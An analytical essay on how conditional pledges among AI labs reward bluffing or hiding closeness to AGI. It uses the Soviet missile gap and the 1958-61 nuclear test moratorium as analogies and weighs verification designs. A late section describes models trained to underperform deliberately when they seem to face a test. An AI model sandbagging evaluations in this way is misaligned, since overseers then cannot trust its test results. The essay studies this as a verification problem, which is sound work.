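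The pledger is better placed than a customer in one respect, because it can insist on a supervised test before it acts.

### One announcement, several audiences

Sorescu, Shankar and Kushwaha (2007) describe early product announcements as signals to customers, competitors, distributors and investors. They note that an announcement can deter rivals from entering a market but can also provoke an unwelcome reaction from them.

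In *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware*, Ofek and Ergin Turut (2013) study a company whose product announcements affect two of these audiences. An announcement may persuade customers to wait for the product, but it also affects whether a rival develops the same thing. If the company forecasts the market well and would gain little extra demand from an announcement, it says nothing, even when it plans to develop the product. This is presumably because the rival would infer from those plans that the market is worth entering. If the company forecasts well and would gain a lot of demand, it announces its plans truthfully. According to the paper, this can happen even when a false announcement carries no later penalty, because the company cares about both audiences.

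An AI lab has to consider investors and recruits as well as rivals and regulators. Investors may pay more for shares in a lab that seems close to AGI, and researchers may be keener to join it. What the lab wants people to believe therefore depends on more than its pledge.

In some cases, these opposing effects keep a lab honest. Suppose that claiming to be close to AGI is worth 10 to a lab that really is close, because investors and recruits respond. A distant lab gains only 6, because it will disappoint them later. The claim also leads regulators to impose restrictions that cost either lab 8. The following illustrative figures show each lab's gain if its audiences believe the claim:

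| Effect of claiming to be close | Lab that is close | Lab that is distant |
|---|---|---|
| Investors and recruits | +10 | +6 |
| Regulators | −8 | −8 |
| **Total without a pledge** | **+2** | **−2** |
| A pledged rival halts | +5 | +5 |
| **Total with a pledge** | **+7** | **+3** |

Without a pledge, only a lab that is close to AGI claims to be, so everyone can believe the claim. The pledge gives a distant lab a reason to make the same claim. If both labs make it, investors and regulators learn less than they did without the pledge. The pledger learns nothing from the claim, and will not halt if it was sceptical to begin with.

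A stricter regulator could restore honesty in this example by raising the cost of the claim to between 11 and 15. The distant lab would then lose by claiming to be close, while the close lab would still gain. If the cost rose above 15, neither lab would make the claim, and a lab with real progress would have reason to hide it.

Telling each audience a different story in private works only as long as the audiences do not tell each other what they heard. Recruits are especially risky to mislead because they soon see the lab's real progress, and some will later work for its rivals.

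## The missile gap and the nuclear test moratorium

An early announcement can make competitors give up, but it can also make them work harder. The Soviet Union took this risk in the late 1950s, when its leaders boasted of long-range missiles they had hardly begun to deploy. In 1961 it broke a conditional promise not to test nuclear weapons, after months of preparation that the promise did not forbid. The missile boasts resemble a lab feigning progress, and the test preparations a lab using a pause to get ready for its end.

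### The missiles that Khrushchev claimed

In August 1957 TASS, the Soviet news agency, announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The first two Sputnik satellites followed that autumn. These achievements were real, but in February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also said that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". Foreigners had no good way to check this. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), an internal CIA history, reports that the agency's analysts accepted the claim as fact in a paper that June.

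Americans called the lead they expected the Soviet Union to gain the "missile gap". The highest official forecast came soon after Sputnik, according to the CIA's *Documentation for the Alleged "Missile Gap"* (1970), a file that includes a 1968 review of what went wrong. Analysts then lowered their figures only gradually until 1961:

| Date | American estimate of the Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Possibly 500 operational missiles by some point between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
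| August 1959 | About 10 missiles in the short term, and at most 400 to 500, possibly by late 1962 (a panel of outside experts) |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers in mid-1961 |
| August 1960 | Little change for mid-1961; between 200 and 700 missiles by mid-1963, depending on the agency |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers at that time; the Army and Navy said "a few", the Air Force at least 120 |
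| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers at that time |

Later analysis put the number of Soviet launchers at four in mid-1961, so the February 1960 forecast was at least 35 times too high. The Soviet Union had 38 launchers in mid-1962 and 91 in mid-1963.

The first Soviet ICBM, which Americans called the SS-6, was a good rocket but impractical as a weapon because it was huge, needed elaborate support facilities, and could not be left fuelled for long. The CIA later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided some time in 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better missile. If so, Khrushchev made his boast after he had chosen not to build the force it implied.

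A report that the CIA circulated in May 1961 also provides some direct evidence of intent. Its source was Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for the United States and Britain. He called the missile gap a hoax and said that Khrushchev cared more about seeming to have a huge ICBM programme than about having one. One informant's account of a leader's motives would be weak evidence alone, but this one fits both the 1958 decision and the number of launchers. No comparable evidence about AI labs is public.

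### Why the claim survived for so long

American analysts could monitor Soviet test flights, so they knew roughly how far the missile could fly and how large a warhead it carried, but they knew very little about how many the Soviet Union was building. In a draft briefing from February 1961, Sherman Kent, who chaired the CIA's Board of National Estimates, wrote that the evidence on production and deployment was so fragmentary that he would have preferred to give no numbers. He gave them anyway because the threat was too important for defence planners to ignore.

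Sputnik and the test flights proved that the Soviet Union could build a powerful rocket, which made it easier to believe, wrongly, that it was building hundreds. An AI lab could benefit from the same mistake if people took a genuine, impressive result from a supervised test as proof of the lab's claim that it was about to build AGI.

Some evidence correctly suggested that the Soviet ICBM programme was smaller than forecast. In August 1959 the panel of outside experts noted that the Soviet Union had carried out only 15 ICBM tests since the panel's last meeting, although the panel had expected 20 to 30. It concluded that the programme was proceeding at a "deliberate" pace. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the known test range. The CIA's Roland Inlow estimated that a programme on the forecast scale would need many factories and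 up to 500,000 construction workers, but analysts found no sign of them.

Analysts nevertheless decided that the lack of evidence did not rule out deployment, because American spy planes had photographed only part of the country. Whether this was reasonable depends on how a hidden programme would be spread out. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a large programme exists, and photographs of 30 percent of the likely territory show nothing. If the programme would occupy one site, the chance falls only to about 62 percent. If it would have ten sites in unrelated places, the photographs would probably have caught at least one, so the chance falls to about 6 percent.

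A large programme is much harder to hide than a single site, unless its builders put everything where nobody is looking. The Air Force believed American intelligence was missing critical evidence, and nobody could prove it wrong until coverage improved. By the same reasoning, a lab could probably hide one finished model more easily than the many data centres, suppliers and staff behind a large programme.

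Some Americans also stood to gain from a high or low estimate of Soviet missile numbers. Parkinson and Potter write that the 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate supported the short-term interests of the individual armed services. The Air Force, which ran the American bomber and ICBM forces, argued for the highest Soviet numbers, while the Army and Navy argued for the lowest. Each service may have believed its figure, but a bluff needs less evidence to succeed when part of the audience gains by believing it, as Anthropic would gain from a rival's boast that released it from a pause. British intelligence estimated the Soviet ICBM programme more accurately from much the same raw evidence, so the evidence did not make the American error inevitable.

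### How satellites and a spy corrected the estimates

On 1 May 1960, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on its way to photograph suspected missile sites, and U-2 flights over Soviet territory ended. In August, CORONA, a secret American satellite programme, returned its first usable photographs of the Soviet Union. They were less sharp than the U-2's but covered a much larger area. A mission in December photographed an ICBM site for the first time, and photographs from June and July 1961 revealed two ICBM complexes.

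Other evidence helped analysts interpret the pictures. In October 1960 a new missile exploded at the test range and killed or injured hundreds of people. The Soviet press did not report the explosion, but Moscow radio announced that the commander of the missile forces had died in an air crash. American analysts also noticed an unusual number of flights to the range, and they gradually worked out that the Soviet Union was testing a replacement for the SS-6. This conclusion and Penkovsky's reports weakened their assumption that the Soviet Union would deploy the SS-6 widely.

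In September 1961 the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and four days later a newspaper columnist published the main finding. Day argues in *Of myths and missiles* that definitive proof came only late that year, when a satellite mission ruled out large deployments in unexplored parts of Siberia. He thinks John F. Kennedy could legitimately side with the Air Force until then, even though unbiased CIA analysts thought its claims exaggerated.

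Despite a determined search, the United States took more than two and a half years to disprove Khrushchev's 1959 claim. A lab that needed a rival to halt for only six months could get the full halt long before an investigation that slow exposed its false claim.

### What the bluff won and what it provoked

One aim of the boasts was probably to win concessions over Berlin. Khrushchev made his February 1959 claim while threatening to sign a separate peace treaty with East Germany unless the West agreed to a settlement within six months. NATO held together, and the deadline passed without a treaty. The Soviet Union may also have wanted to deter an attack while its missile force was tiny. The boasts might have made American leaders more cautious in a crisis, but it is hard to tell, because the United States had good reasons to avoid nuclear war in any case.

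The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* says that both the Eisenhower and Kennedy administrations struggled to make policy against a Soviet advantage that they thought was growing. The United States accelerated its missile programmes. It had about 40 operational ICBMs by the autumn of 1961, roughly ten times the Soviet number, and more than 1,000 by 1967. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, made clear to the Soviet Union in a speech that the Americans no longer believed in the gap. Khrushchev could no longer benefit from the bluff, and he now faced a stronger opponent.

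It is uncertain how much of the American build-up Khrushchev's boasts caused. The CIA's 1968 review attributes the original alarm largely to real Soviet progress in missiles and space flight, which would have prompted some response even without the boasts. The build-up also continued after the September 1961 correction, when American leaders knew they were ahead. But if the Soviet government had denied mass-producing missiles and let foreigners confirm the denial, American critics would have had much less reason to demand more missiles.

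A lab that feigns proximity to AGI takes a similar gamble. Let *y* be the chance that its rival yields and 1 − *y* the chance that the rival speeds up. If the lab gains 10 when the rival yields and loses 5 when the rival speeds up, the bluff is worthwhile when *y* is above one third. If the loss is 20, *y* has to be above two thirds. A trusted promise to halt raises *y*, so it can make an otherwise losing bluff attractive. The United States had made no promise to yield if the Soviet Union got ahead, and it had the money and industry to catch up.

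The leading AI labs may have less room to speed up, since they already compete hard for chips and staff. Their easiest response to a frightening announcement could be to spend less time on safety, as the losing side does in some of the race models. A bluff could then raise the risk of disaster without speeding up the rival's research much.

Sometimes a state wants its rival to react. In *Selective Disclosure*, a study for American defence planners, Mahnken (2020) explains that hiding a capability delays a rival's response and revealing it can provoke one. He suggests revealing technological dead ends to make a rival waste money on countermeasures, and even hinting at capabilities that do not exist. An AI lab could boast about a method it has privately abandoned. Whether this helps the lab depends on what the rival does with its extra effort. One of Mahnken's tests is how quickly the rival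 can counter the capability. The Soviet missile boast was a poor choice by that test, because the United States could respond by building useful missiles.

### A promise not to test unless the West did

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a test ban in Geneva. This moratorium was never a treaty. The United States suspended its tests for a year at a time, and the Soviet Union, which had not agreed to the same suspension, carried out its last test of 1958 on 3 November.

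In August 1959 the Soviet government promised not to resume nuclear explosions "if the Western Powers do not resume tests of atomic and hydrogen weapons", according to *Atom Tests*, a N.Z. Press Association report from Moscow. Only a Western resumption would free it from the pledge. The United States took a looser position in December, when Eisenhower said that it would consider itself free to test once its voluntary suspension expired at the end of the year. He said it would announce its intention before testing, but not how far in advance.

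France, which was not taking part in the Geneva talks, exploded its first atomic bomb in the Sahara in February 1960 and had tested three more by the end of April 1961. The Soviet pledge did not specify which countries were the "Western Powers", so the Soviet Union could argue that tests by France, a NATO member, met the condition. But France had not tested before 1960 and so had nothing to resume, and the Soviet Union did not act on this argument for a year and a half.

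On 30 August 1961 TASS announced that the Soviet Union would resume testing. Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface* (2023) quotes the government's statement that it "has been forced to take this step" by an international situation that imperialist countries had created. Time reported that Moscow blamed NATO, particularly the French tests and West German rearmament. The first explosion came about 32 hours after the announcement, so preparations must have begun before it. The Soviet Union carried out at least 45 tests in 65 days.

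The French tests look more like an excuse than a cause. American analysts did not mention them when they assessed Soviet motives a week later, in an estimate the Office of the Historian published as *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961). They cited military reasons, such as work on missile defence, and Western firmness over Berlin. A loosely worded condition had given the Soviet Union an excuse it could use whenever it wanted to test. An AI company could have a similar excuse if its promise lapsed whenever "another developer" released a dangerous model, because some minor developer might already have done so.

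### How long the Soviet Union had been preparing

The same estimate judged that Soviet leaders probably decided in late July 1961 to test, but that preparations at the test sites had been under way "for many months". In November Herbert Scoville of the CIA gave senior officials a more detailed account, published in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*. He thought the logistics had probably begun in the spring and the heavy build-up in the north in July. Weapons designers had worked vigorously since 1958.

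The promise covered only explosions, so preparing for tests did not break it. The preparations also do not prove that the Soviet Union had always meant to break its word. The September estimate suggests that in early 1961 Soviet leaders expected the United States to test first, which would have given them a reason to prepare.

Estimating a rival's preparation time from one's own can also mislead. The Soviet Union announced a halt to nuclear testing in March 1958 and resumed that autumn. Time's *The Atom Tumult Fallout* reported that American experts, who needed 18 months to prepare a full series, were certain that the Russians had begun planning the new tests before they finished the old ones. According to Scoville, the logistics for the much larger 1961 series took about half a year or less.

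Outsiders detected the explosions quickly. Three acoustic stations picked up the first one on the day it happened. American intelligence also learned of the resumption shortly before TASS announced it, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, and the White House replied within about two hours. It is less clear how much American officials understood of the preparations while they were under way. In April analysts had assessed whether the Soviet Union might be testing in secret, which the promise did forbid.

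The United States resumed underground tests within weeks, and Kennedy said in *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption* that Soviet testing had made this necessary. But underground tests were slow and gave poorer measurements. In November, American planners aimed to restart atmospheric tests in April 1962, seven months after the Soviet Union had done so. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, thought that the Soviet Union had caught up in some areas of thermonuclear weapons and perhaps moved ahead. But Scoville expected the Soviet Union to need six to nine months before it could test anything else, which limited its advantage.

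### Promises that cover only the visible act

Seaborg worried most that even a signed treaty would not stop the Soviet Union from preparing another test series. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, asked whether the negotiators could add anything to prevent this, but the officials at the November meeting could think of nothing. One suggested that the United States prepare as well. Seaborg considered this unworkable, and Bundy agreed that it would be hard for the country to prepare for tests it had promised by treaty not to conduct. Such a promise can therefore weaken the side that takes it more seriously.

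A pause in AI training could have the same flaw. Suppose that a new model takes eight months of preparation and four months of training, and that all labs agree not to start large training runs for six months. The pause would delay a lab that was about to start training by six months, but it would not delay a lab that had just begun to prepare, since that lab would not be ready to train until month eight. The second lab could therefore appear cooperative by joining the pause without changing its plans.

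Extending the promise to preparation is hard because designing experiments, collecting data and ordering chips are ordinary work for an AI company, and much of that work also serves existing products or safety research. A lab trying to comply would not know what it had to stop, and if a lab broke the promise, it could usually offer an innocent explanation.

### Where the comparison with AI companies fails

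Outsiders can count launchers and nuclear explosions, but a satellite photograph of a data centre does not show how capable the models inside are. The Soviet Union also needed years to turn a working missile into a large force, whereas a lab with a finished model can run many copies as soon as it has enough chips. Outsiders who discovered the model late would therefore have less time to respond.

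In other ways, companies are easier to investigate. Their employees change jobs and talk to each other, customers test their products, and courts and regulators can demand documents. A listed company that lies to investors risks heavy penalties. Khrushchev faced none of this, and the United States had to rely on spies, satellites and intercepted signals.

The cases also differ from a rival-conditioned pledge about AGI in what set off the response. The United States had not promised to yield if the Soviet Union seemed to be ahead in missiles, so the missile gap shows how a rival that has made no such promise may react to a boast. The test moratorium included a conditional promise, but its trigger was another country's explosion, which is far easier to recognise than AGI.

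### Threats to sabotage a leading project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states can deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that gets close to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Such a threat gives the leading project a strong reason to conceal its proximity, and makes feigning proximity dangerous, since a successful bluff could provoke an attack. The paper answers that sabotage would begin with espionage, with intelligence agencies learning the details of rival projects and finding out what to target. This is plausible, because large AI projects depend on many people and on buildings that are hard to hide. But American intelligence overestimated the Soviet missile force for almost four years, and counting launchers is easier than judging an unreleased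 model. A state with poor information could attack a project that was nowhere near superintelligence or overlook one that was. Companies can't lawfully threaten each other with sabotage, so a lab that hid its progress to avoid it would be hiding mainly from foreign governments.

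## Designs that reduce the reward for misreporting

A threat of sabotage rewards a lab for hiding its progress, while a promise of help rewards it for boasting. The best safeguard therefore depends on what a promise offers and who has to act on it:

| Case | Trigger | Who gains from which false belief | Evidence required | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause | A safety-conscious project comes close to AGI before OpenAI does | A rival, if it seems close; OpenAI, if the rival seems distant or careless | None specified | OpenAI stops competing and helps |
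| OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI | OpenAI, if AGI seems to have arrived; Microsoft, if it does not | Confirmation by an expert panel | OpenAI's payments and some of Microsoft's rights end |
| Anthropic's lead-conditioned pause | Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and no rival soon will | Anthropic, if its lead seems small; a trailing rival, if it seems distant | "Clear evidence", as judged by Anthropic | Anthropic delays its model |
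| OpenAI's exception for a rival's release | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI, if the system seems dangerous or poorly protected | OpenAI's own confirmation, which it must announce | OpenAI may relax some safeguards |
| Mutual slowdown proposed in 2026 | Other labs slow down too | A lab that keeps racing, if it seems to have slowed | Not yet agreed | Every lab slows down |
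| Soviet missile claims, 1959–61 | None, because nobody had made a promise | The Soviet Union, if it seemed ahead | None | The United States built more missiles |
| Soviet pledge not to test, 1959–61 | Western powers resume nuclear tests | The Soviet Union, if French tests seemed to count | None specified, though explosions were easy to detect | The Soviet Union resumed testing |

Only the Microsoft contract required an outsider to confirm the trigger. Several of the responses are also large and come all at once, so a successful falsehood is valuable. A designer can change the evidence, the response or the burden of making a claim, but a change that discourages feigning may do nothing about concealment, or even encourage it.

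### Supervised demonstrations instead of forecasts

Nobody can check a two-year forecast of AGI until the two years are up. Instead of relying on a forecast, a pledge can take effect when a lab's model completes specified tasks under outside supervision. The lab then cannot trigger the pledge with an announcement alone.

In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme with this kind of trigger for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It concerns dangerous capabilities, such as designing biological weapons, and has five steps:

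1. Developers or outside assessors test the most advanced models.
2. If a model fails, meaning that it shows a dangerous capability, its developer stops training it and pauses work on similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models too.
4. The developer studies the capability and adds safeguards, perhaps with outside help.
5. Developers resume work once they reach a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that started the pause.

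The scheme could rely on public pressure, a contract between developers, a "mutual auditor" that tests every participant's models, or the law. Alaga and Schuett think the law should eventually require pauses, but they consider the mutual auditor especially promising because it is useful and realistic. They like public pressure least, partly because developers could run their own tests in ways that keep their models below the threshold.

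Because a failed test halts every lab, some labs may want to fail. Alaga and Schuett warn that a leading lab could dishonestly trigger a pause to delay its competitors, and that a lagging lab might want a pause to catch up. They recommend transparent tests and protection for whistleblowers, since faking a failure would probably involve several teams. An auditor that runs the tests itself is a stronger safeguard, because a lab cannot easily make a model show a capability it lacks. But a leading lab with a truly dangerous model could still submit it at a convenient moment.

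Demonstrations are much less useful against concealment. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that a lab is close to AGI, and that 80 percent of close labs and 5 percent of distant ones would pass a test of AGI-like abilities if they tried their best. If labs do try their best, a pass raises the chance to about 0.87 and a fail lowers it to about 0.08. But if being close brings restrictions and every close lab fails on purpose, a fail leaves the chance at about 0.31.

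### Smaller steps that the pledger can reverse

Under the earlier penalty formula, halving the gain from a bluff halves the penalty needed to deter it. If outsiders detect a bluff 20 percent of the time, deterring one that would win a response worth 10 to the lab requires a penalty of 40. If the response is worth only 5, the required penalty falls to 20.

The pledger can do even better by splitting its response into stages and asking for new evidence before each one. Suppose it splits a halt worth 10 into four stages worth 2.5 each, and each stage has a separate 20 percent chance of exposing a bluff. A lab that bluffed its way through all four stages would still gain 10, but it would risk exposure at every stage, so a penalty of 10 is enough to deter bluffing. This works only if the checks are different enough. If a lab that can fool one check can fool them all, the necessary penalty is 40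 again.

Graded responses also discourage vagueness. If the response is all-or-nothing, a lab with middling evidence can get itself grouped with stronger labs by proving only that it is "at least middling". If the amount of help instead rises with the estimated chance that a lab is close to AGI, a lab whose evidence supports a chance of 0.8 will not want to be treated as a lab with a chance of 0.6. It will show all its evidence, and the middling lab will no longer benefit from being grouped with it.

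If the pledger can reverse its response, a bluff also benefits a lab for less time. A lab that secures a six-month halt by bluffing but fails a review after two months gets only a third of the time it wanted.

However, gradual responses may be too slow when a claim is true. With three months between tests, a lab that really was close would wait nine months for the fourth stage of help, and AGI might arrive first. A pause that is easy to end also lets labs prepare for its end, as the Soviet Union prepared its nuclear tests. Alaga and Schuett warn that developers could keep improving their algorithms during a pause, then make a sudden leap when they regain full use of their computers. They recommend restrictions that slow capabilities research, but these are much harder to check than a ban on large training runs.

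### Penalties and other costly signals

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They consider four kinds of costly signal, actions whose cost may make a promise more believable. All four have equivalents for a lab that claims to be close to AGI:

| Signal | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | Example between states | Equivalent for a lab |
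|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes | A public promise that would be embarrassing to break | A fine for a false claim |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | The expense of mobilising troops | A non-refundable fee for making a claim |
| Installment cost | Later | No | The upkeep of a nuclear base abroad | Annual payments for a team of inspectors |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes | Bomb shelters, which later reduce losses in a war | A deposit that the lab recovers if its claim is true |

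Patell and Guest argue that sunk and installment costs are poor evidence of restraint. An aggressive state gains more than a peaceful one from avoiding an attack while it builds power, so it will accept these costs too. A fee for claiming to be close to AGI could fail in the same way. A distant lab may value a rival's halt more than a close lab does, because the close lab might win anyway. If the halt is worth 10 to the distant lab and 6 to the close one, a fee of 7 deters the close lab's true claim but not the distant lab's false one.

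Fines and deposits are more promising because a lab loses the money only if its claim is false. But Patell and Guest point out that a cost that seems large now may seem trivial to a state that has become vastly more powerful, and that a state's intentions can change. Similarly, a lab that expects enormous profits from AGI may not fear a fine, and its next chief executive may care less about keeping the company's word. A deposit at least avoids the problem of collecting money from a company too powerful to sue, but it can't exceed what the lab can afford, which may be less than the lab stands to gain.

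Better detection helps more than a bigger fine. If whistleblower protection raised the chance of detection from 20 to 40 percent, the penalty needed to deter a developer that would gain 10 from undetected misreporting would fall from 40 to 15.

Penalties work only against claims that someone can prove false, so they do not deter companies from making vague boasts or choosing the most flattering true figure. A penalty for concealment has no effect until someone finds the hidden model.

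### Duties for whoever claims to be close

A pledge can also impose duties on the lab that claims to be close to AGI. It could bar the lab from training anything more capable than the model it says is close until outsiders approve its safeguards. This would delay a lab that was close somewhat, but it would leave a lab that made the claim falsely with a model far short of AGI.

Suppose a claim brings either lab a gain of 10, and the duties cost a close lab 4 and a distant one 15:

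| | Close lab | Distant lab |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the pledger's response | +10 | +10 |
| Cost of the duties | −4 | −15 |
| **Total** | **+6** | **−5** |

Only the close lab makes the claim, so the pledger can believe it even without a perfect test. This works as long as the duties cost the distant lab more than 10 and the close lab less than 10. If they are mostly paperwork and cost each lab 4, both will make the claim. With a badly chosen duty, only the distant lab might make it. Having to publish research methods, for example, might cost a close lab 15 because its methods are valuable, and a distant lab only 4.

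The same duties can discourage a lab that is close to AGI from saying so if it places little value on the pledger's help, perhaps because it expects to win alone or doubts that the pledger will keep its word. If the help is worth 2 to the lab and the duties set it back 4, coming forward leaves it 2 worse off. Without the duties, it would have gained 2. If no lab comes forward, the pledger may wrongly conclude that none is close.

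Lighter duties for labs that come forward voluntarily could discourage concealment. Suppose a lab that comes forward loses 4 from its duties but receives help worth 2, for a net loss of 2. If it stays silent and outsiders discover its model, it loses 12 and receives no help. Its expected loss from silence is 12 times the chance of discovery, so it will come forward if that chance is above one sixth. Lighter duties therefore still depend on some ability to find hidden models.

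### A third party that releases only a yes or no

A lab close to AGI may also keep quiet because a demonstration would reveal its methods. A pledge can let a third party examine the model in confidence and tell the pledger only whether the lab meets the condition. The lab can then no longer use secrecy as a reason to show nothing.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model one state that may secretly arm and another that wants to monitor it. Inspections have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of inspection does both. In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however tempting cheating was.

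A simplified version for an AI lab shows how the two requirements can conflict. Suppose the lab gains 10 if it cheats on a slowdown undetected and loses 20 if it is caught. Inspectors must then have at least a one-in-three chance of catching it to deter cheating. The slowdown is worth 6 to the lab, but inspections leak information, and the lab's loss from these leaks is 20 times the chance of detection. The lab will therefore accept at most a 30% chance of detection, which is too low. If narrower inspections halve the losses from leaks, it will accept up to 60%, and an agreement becomes possible.

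The United States and the Soviet Union found a narrower inspection of this kind in the 1980s while negotiating a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections almost anywhere at any time, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own secret factories. According to Coe and Vaynman, it later proposed access to a single production site, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

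Outsiders can easily misread a refusal to be inspected. Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction by the time of the 2003 invasion, but it had obstructed inspections that might have helped the United States overthrow Saddam Hussein. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had. If a lab turns away an assessor, the refusal alone likewise does not show whether the lab is hiding a powerful model, protecting a valuable method, or concealing how little progress it has made.

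Both sides must also trust the third party. The United States reportedly used the United Nations inspection commission in Iraq for spying. An assessor with access to several leading labs would be a tempting target for spies, and Alaga and Schuett note that auditors are unlikely to be as well defended as the labs. They suggest letting auditors view a model in a room with no outside connections.

Technology may eventually reduce how much the assessor has to see. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that would run a secret test on a secret model and reveal only the result to each side. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes secure computing clusters that would take in plenty of information but release little more than a finding on compliance. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) explores a mathematical way to check a claim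 about confidential data without learning anything else about it. Patell and Guest report that the hardware could take several years to develop, so it may not be ready when the first labs approach AGI.

Better technology may not make agreements easier. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that tools for monitoring arms agreements can also improve espionage. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* adds that some arms agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that neither would get ahead, whereas an AI race might end in a lasting monopoly. A lab that hopes for such a monopoly has much more to gain from cheating.

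Rivals can learn from even a bare "yes" that someone has succeeded and roughly when. They can learn more by asking repeatedly, since seven well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify an exact whole-number score from 0 to 100. A pledge should therefore limit how often rivals can ask and stop them from choosing the threshold.

### Disclosing only to someone who has already committed

The pledger could still hear "yes" and then refuse to help. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) study how players could protect themselves against this. In their model, each player adopts a binding rule that determines what it will reveal and do, depending on the others' rules.

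The main example is a dispute between two countries over territory. Country 1 offers a division, and Country 2 accepts or fights. If Country 1 thinks Country 2's army is probably weak, it offers little. A strong Country 2 then fights, although both countries would have preferred a more generous settlement to a war. Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also learn which of two places is its weak point.

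Suppose Country 1 would gain 4 from a surprise attack on Country 2's weak point and lose 6 from one on the wrong place. If it has to guess the place with even odds, a surprise attack loses 1 on average, so Country 1 does not launch one. After an inspection, it would know where to attack and could gain 4. A strong Country 2 therefore refuses the inspection, and the war happens even though Country 2 could have proved its strength.

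Conditional disclosure solves this. Country 2 can adopt a rule that admits inspectors only if Country 1's rule commits it to an agreed division and rules out an attack. Country 1's rule can make that commitment on condition that Country 2 discloses its strength. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that rules like these can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could expect if the others punished it while keeping their own secrets. These outcomes include settlements that avoid the war. The model assumes that disclosure is verifiable, so the players don't need an incentive to be truthful.

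For the stop-and-assist clause, this suggests that OpenAI should sign a binding agreement before anyone tests the rival's model, and that the assessor should release the result only if the agreement is in force. OpenAI then couldn't back out after seeing the evidence, so an honest rival would have much less to fear from coming forward.

Rules that depend on each other can deadlock, with each requiring the other party to disclose first. DiGiovanni and Clifton designed a computer program that reads the other players' programs and avoids this deadlock by cooperating unconditionally with a small probability *ε*. A cheater can exploit this, but gains at most (1 − *ε*)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2 percent of that payoff if *ε* is 0.01.

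DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box to inspect each other's code. The box would erase its contents if a copy tried to send out information that another agent had refused to disclose. This would remove the need for a trusted mediator, but DiGiovanni and Clifton say no present-day institution or AI system is transparent enough, or good enough at making conditional commitments, for their result to apply. Companies can imitate the arrangement with a contract and a neutral party that holds the test result, though they would then have to trust that party and perhaps wait for a court to enforce the contract.

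### Internal models and deliberately poor test results

A pledge that counts only released models lets a lab seem further from AGI than it is by delaying a release. Anthropic delayed Mythos for what it said were safety reasons, and another lab could do the same to hide its progress. A pledge can instead require tests during training and as soon as training ends. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an agreement can survive only if cheating is detected within a certain time, and these tests would help meet that limit. A lab secretly working at twice the agreed pace would gain a two-month lead if detection took four months, but only a one-week lead if it took two weeks.

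The assessor would still have to find the internal models. Patell and Guest note that ruling out unknown AI systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power across a country. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that developers declare how they use their chips and that inspectors check those declarations, including claims that a chip is doing something unrelated to AI. Embedded evaluators could compare the declarations with what staff are working on. But a lab that had discovered how to build AGI and not yet trained the model would have no training run to declare.

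A lab might also submit the right model but make it perform badly. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), test results reported by a developer provide very little confidence on their own. If outsiders keep the test questions secret, the developer cannot train the model to fail those particular questions. Alaga and Schuett also suggest long tests in which human assessors keep changing the tasks.

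Verifiers could also check that the lab tested the same model it uses. The GPT-4 model that outside testers examined before its release in 2023 differed from the one OpenAI deployed. Secure hardware could compute a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the model during training, testing and use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that this is one to four years away.

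These replies only partly succeed. Secret questions don't stop a developer from training a model to underperform whenever it seems to be facing a test, and matching fingerprints don't prove that the lab has no better model. A pledge could therefore also bar a lab from selling or using a model for any kind of work the lab said it could not do. This would make deliberate failure expensive, provided that someone could monitor how the lab used the model internally.

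### The antitrust objection

Competition law could block some of these designs, because competitors' promises to slow down can look like an agreement to sell less. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis, warns that American law could treat coordinated pacing this way and that existing exceptions give only partial protection. In September 2026, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* reported on a lawsuit claiming that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. The lawsuit does not establish that they had made any such agreement.

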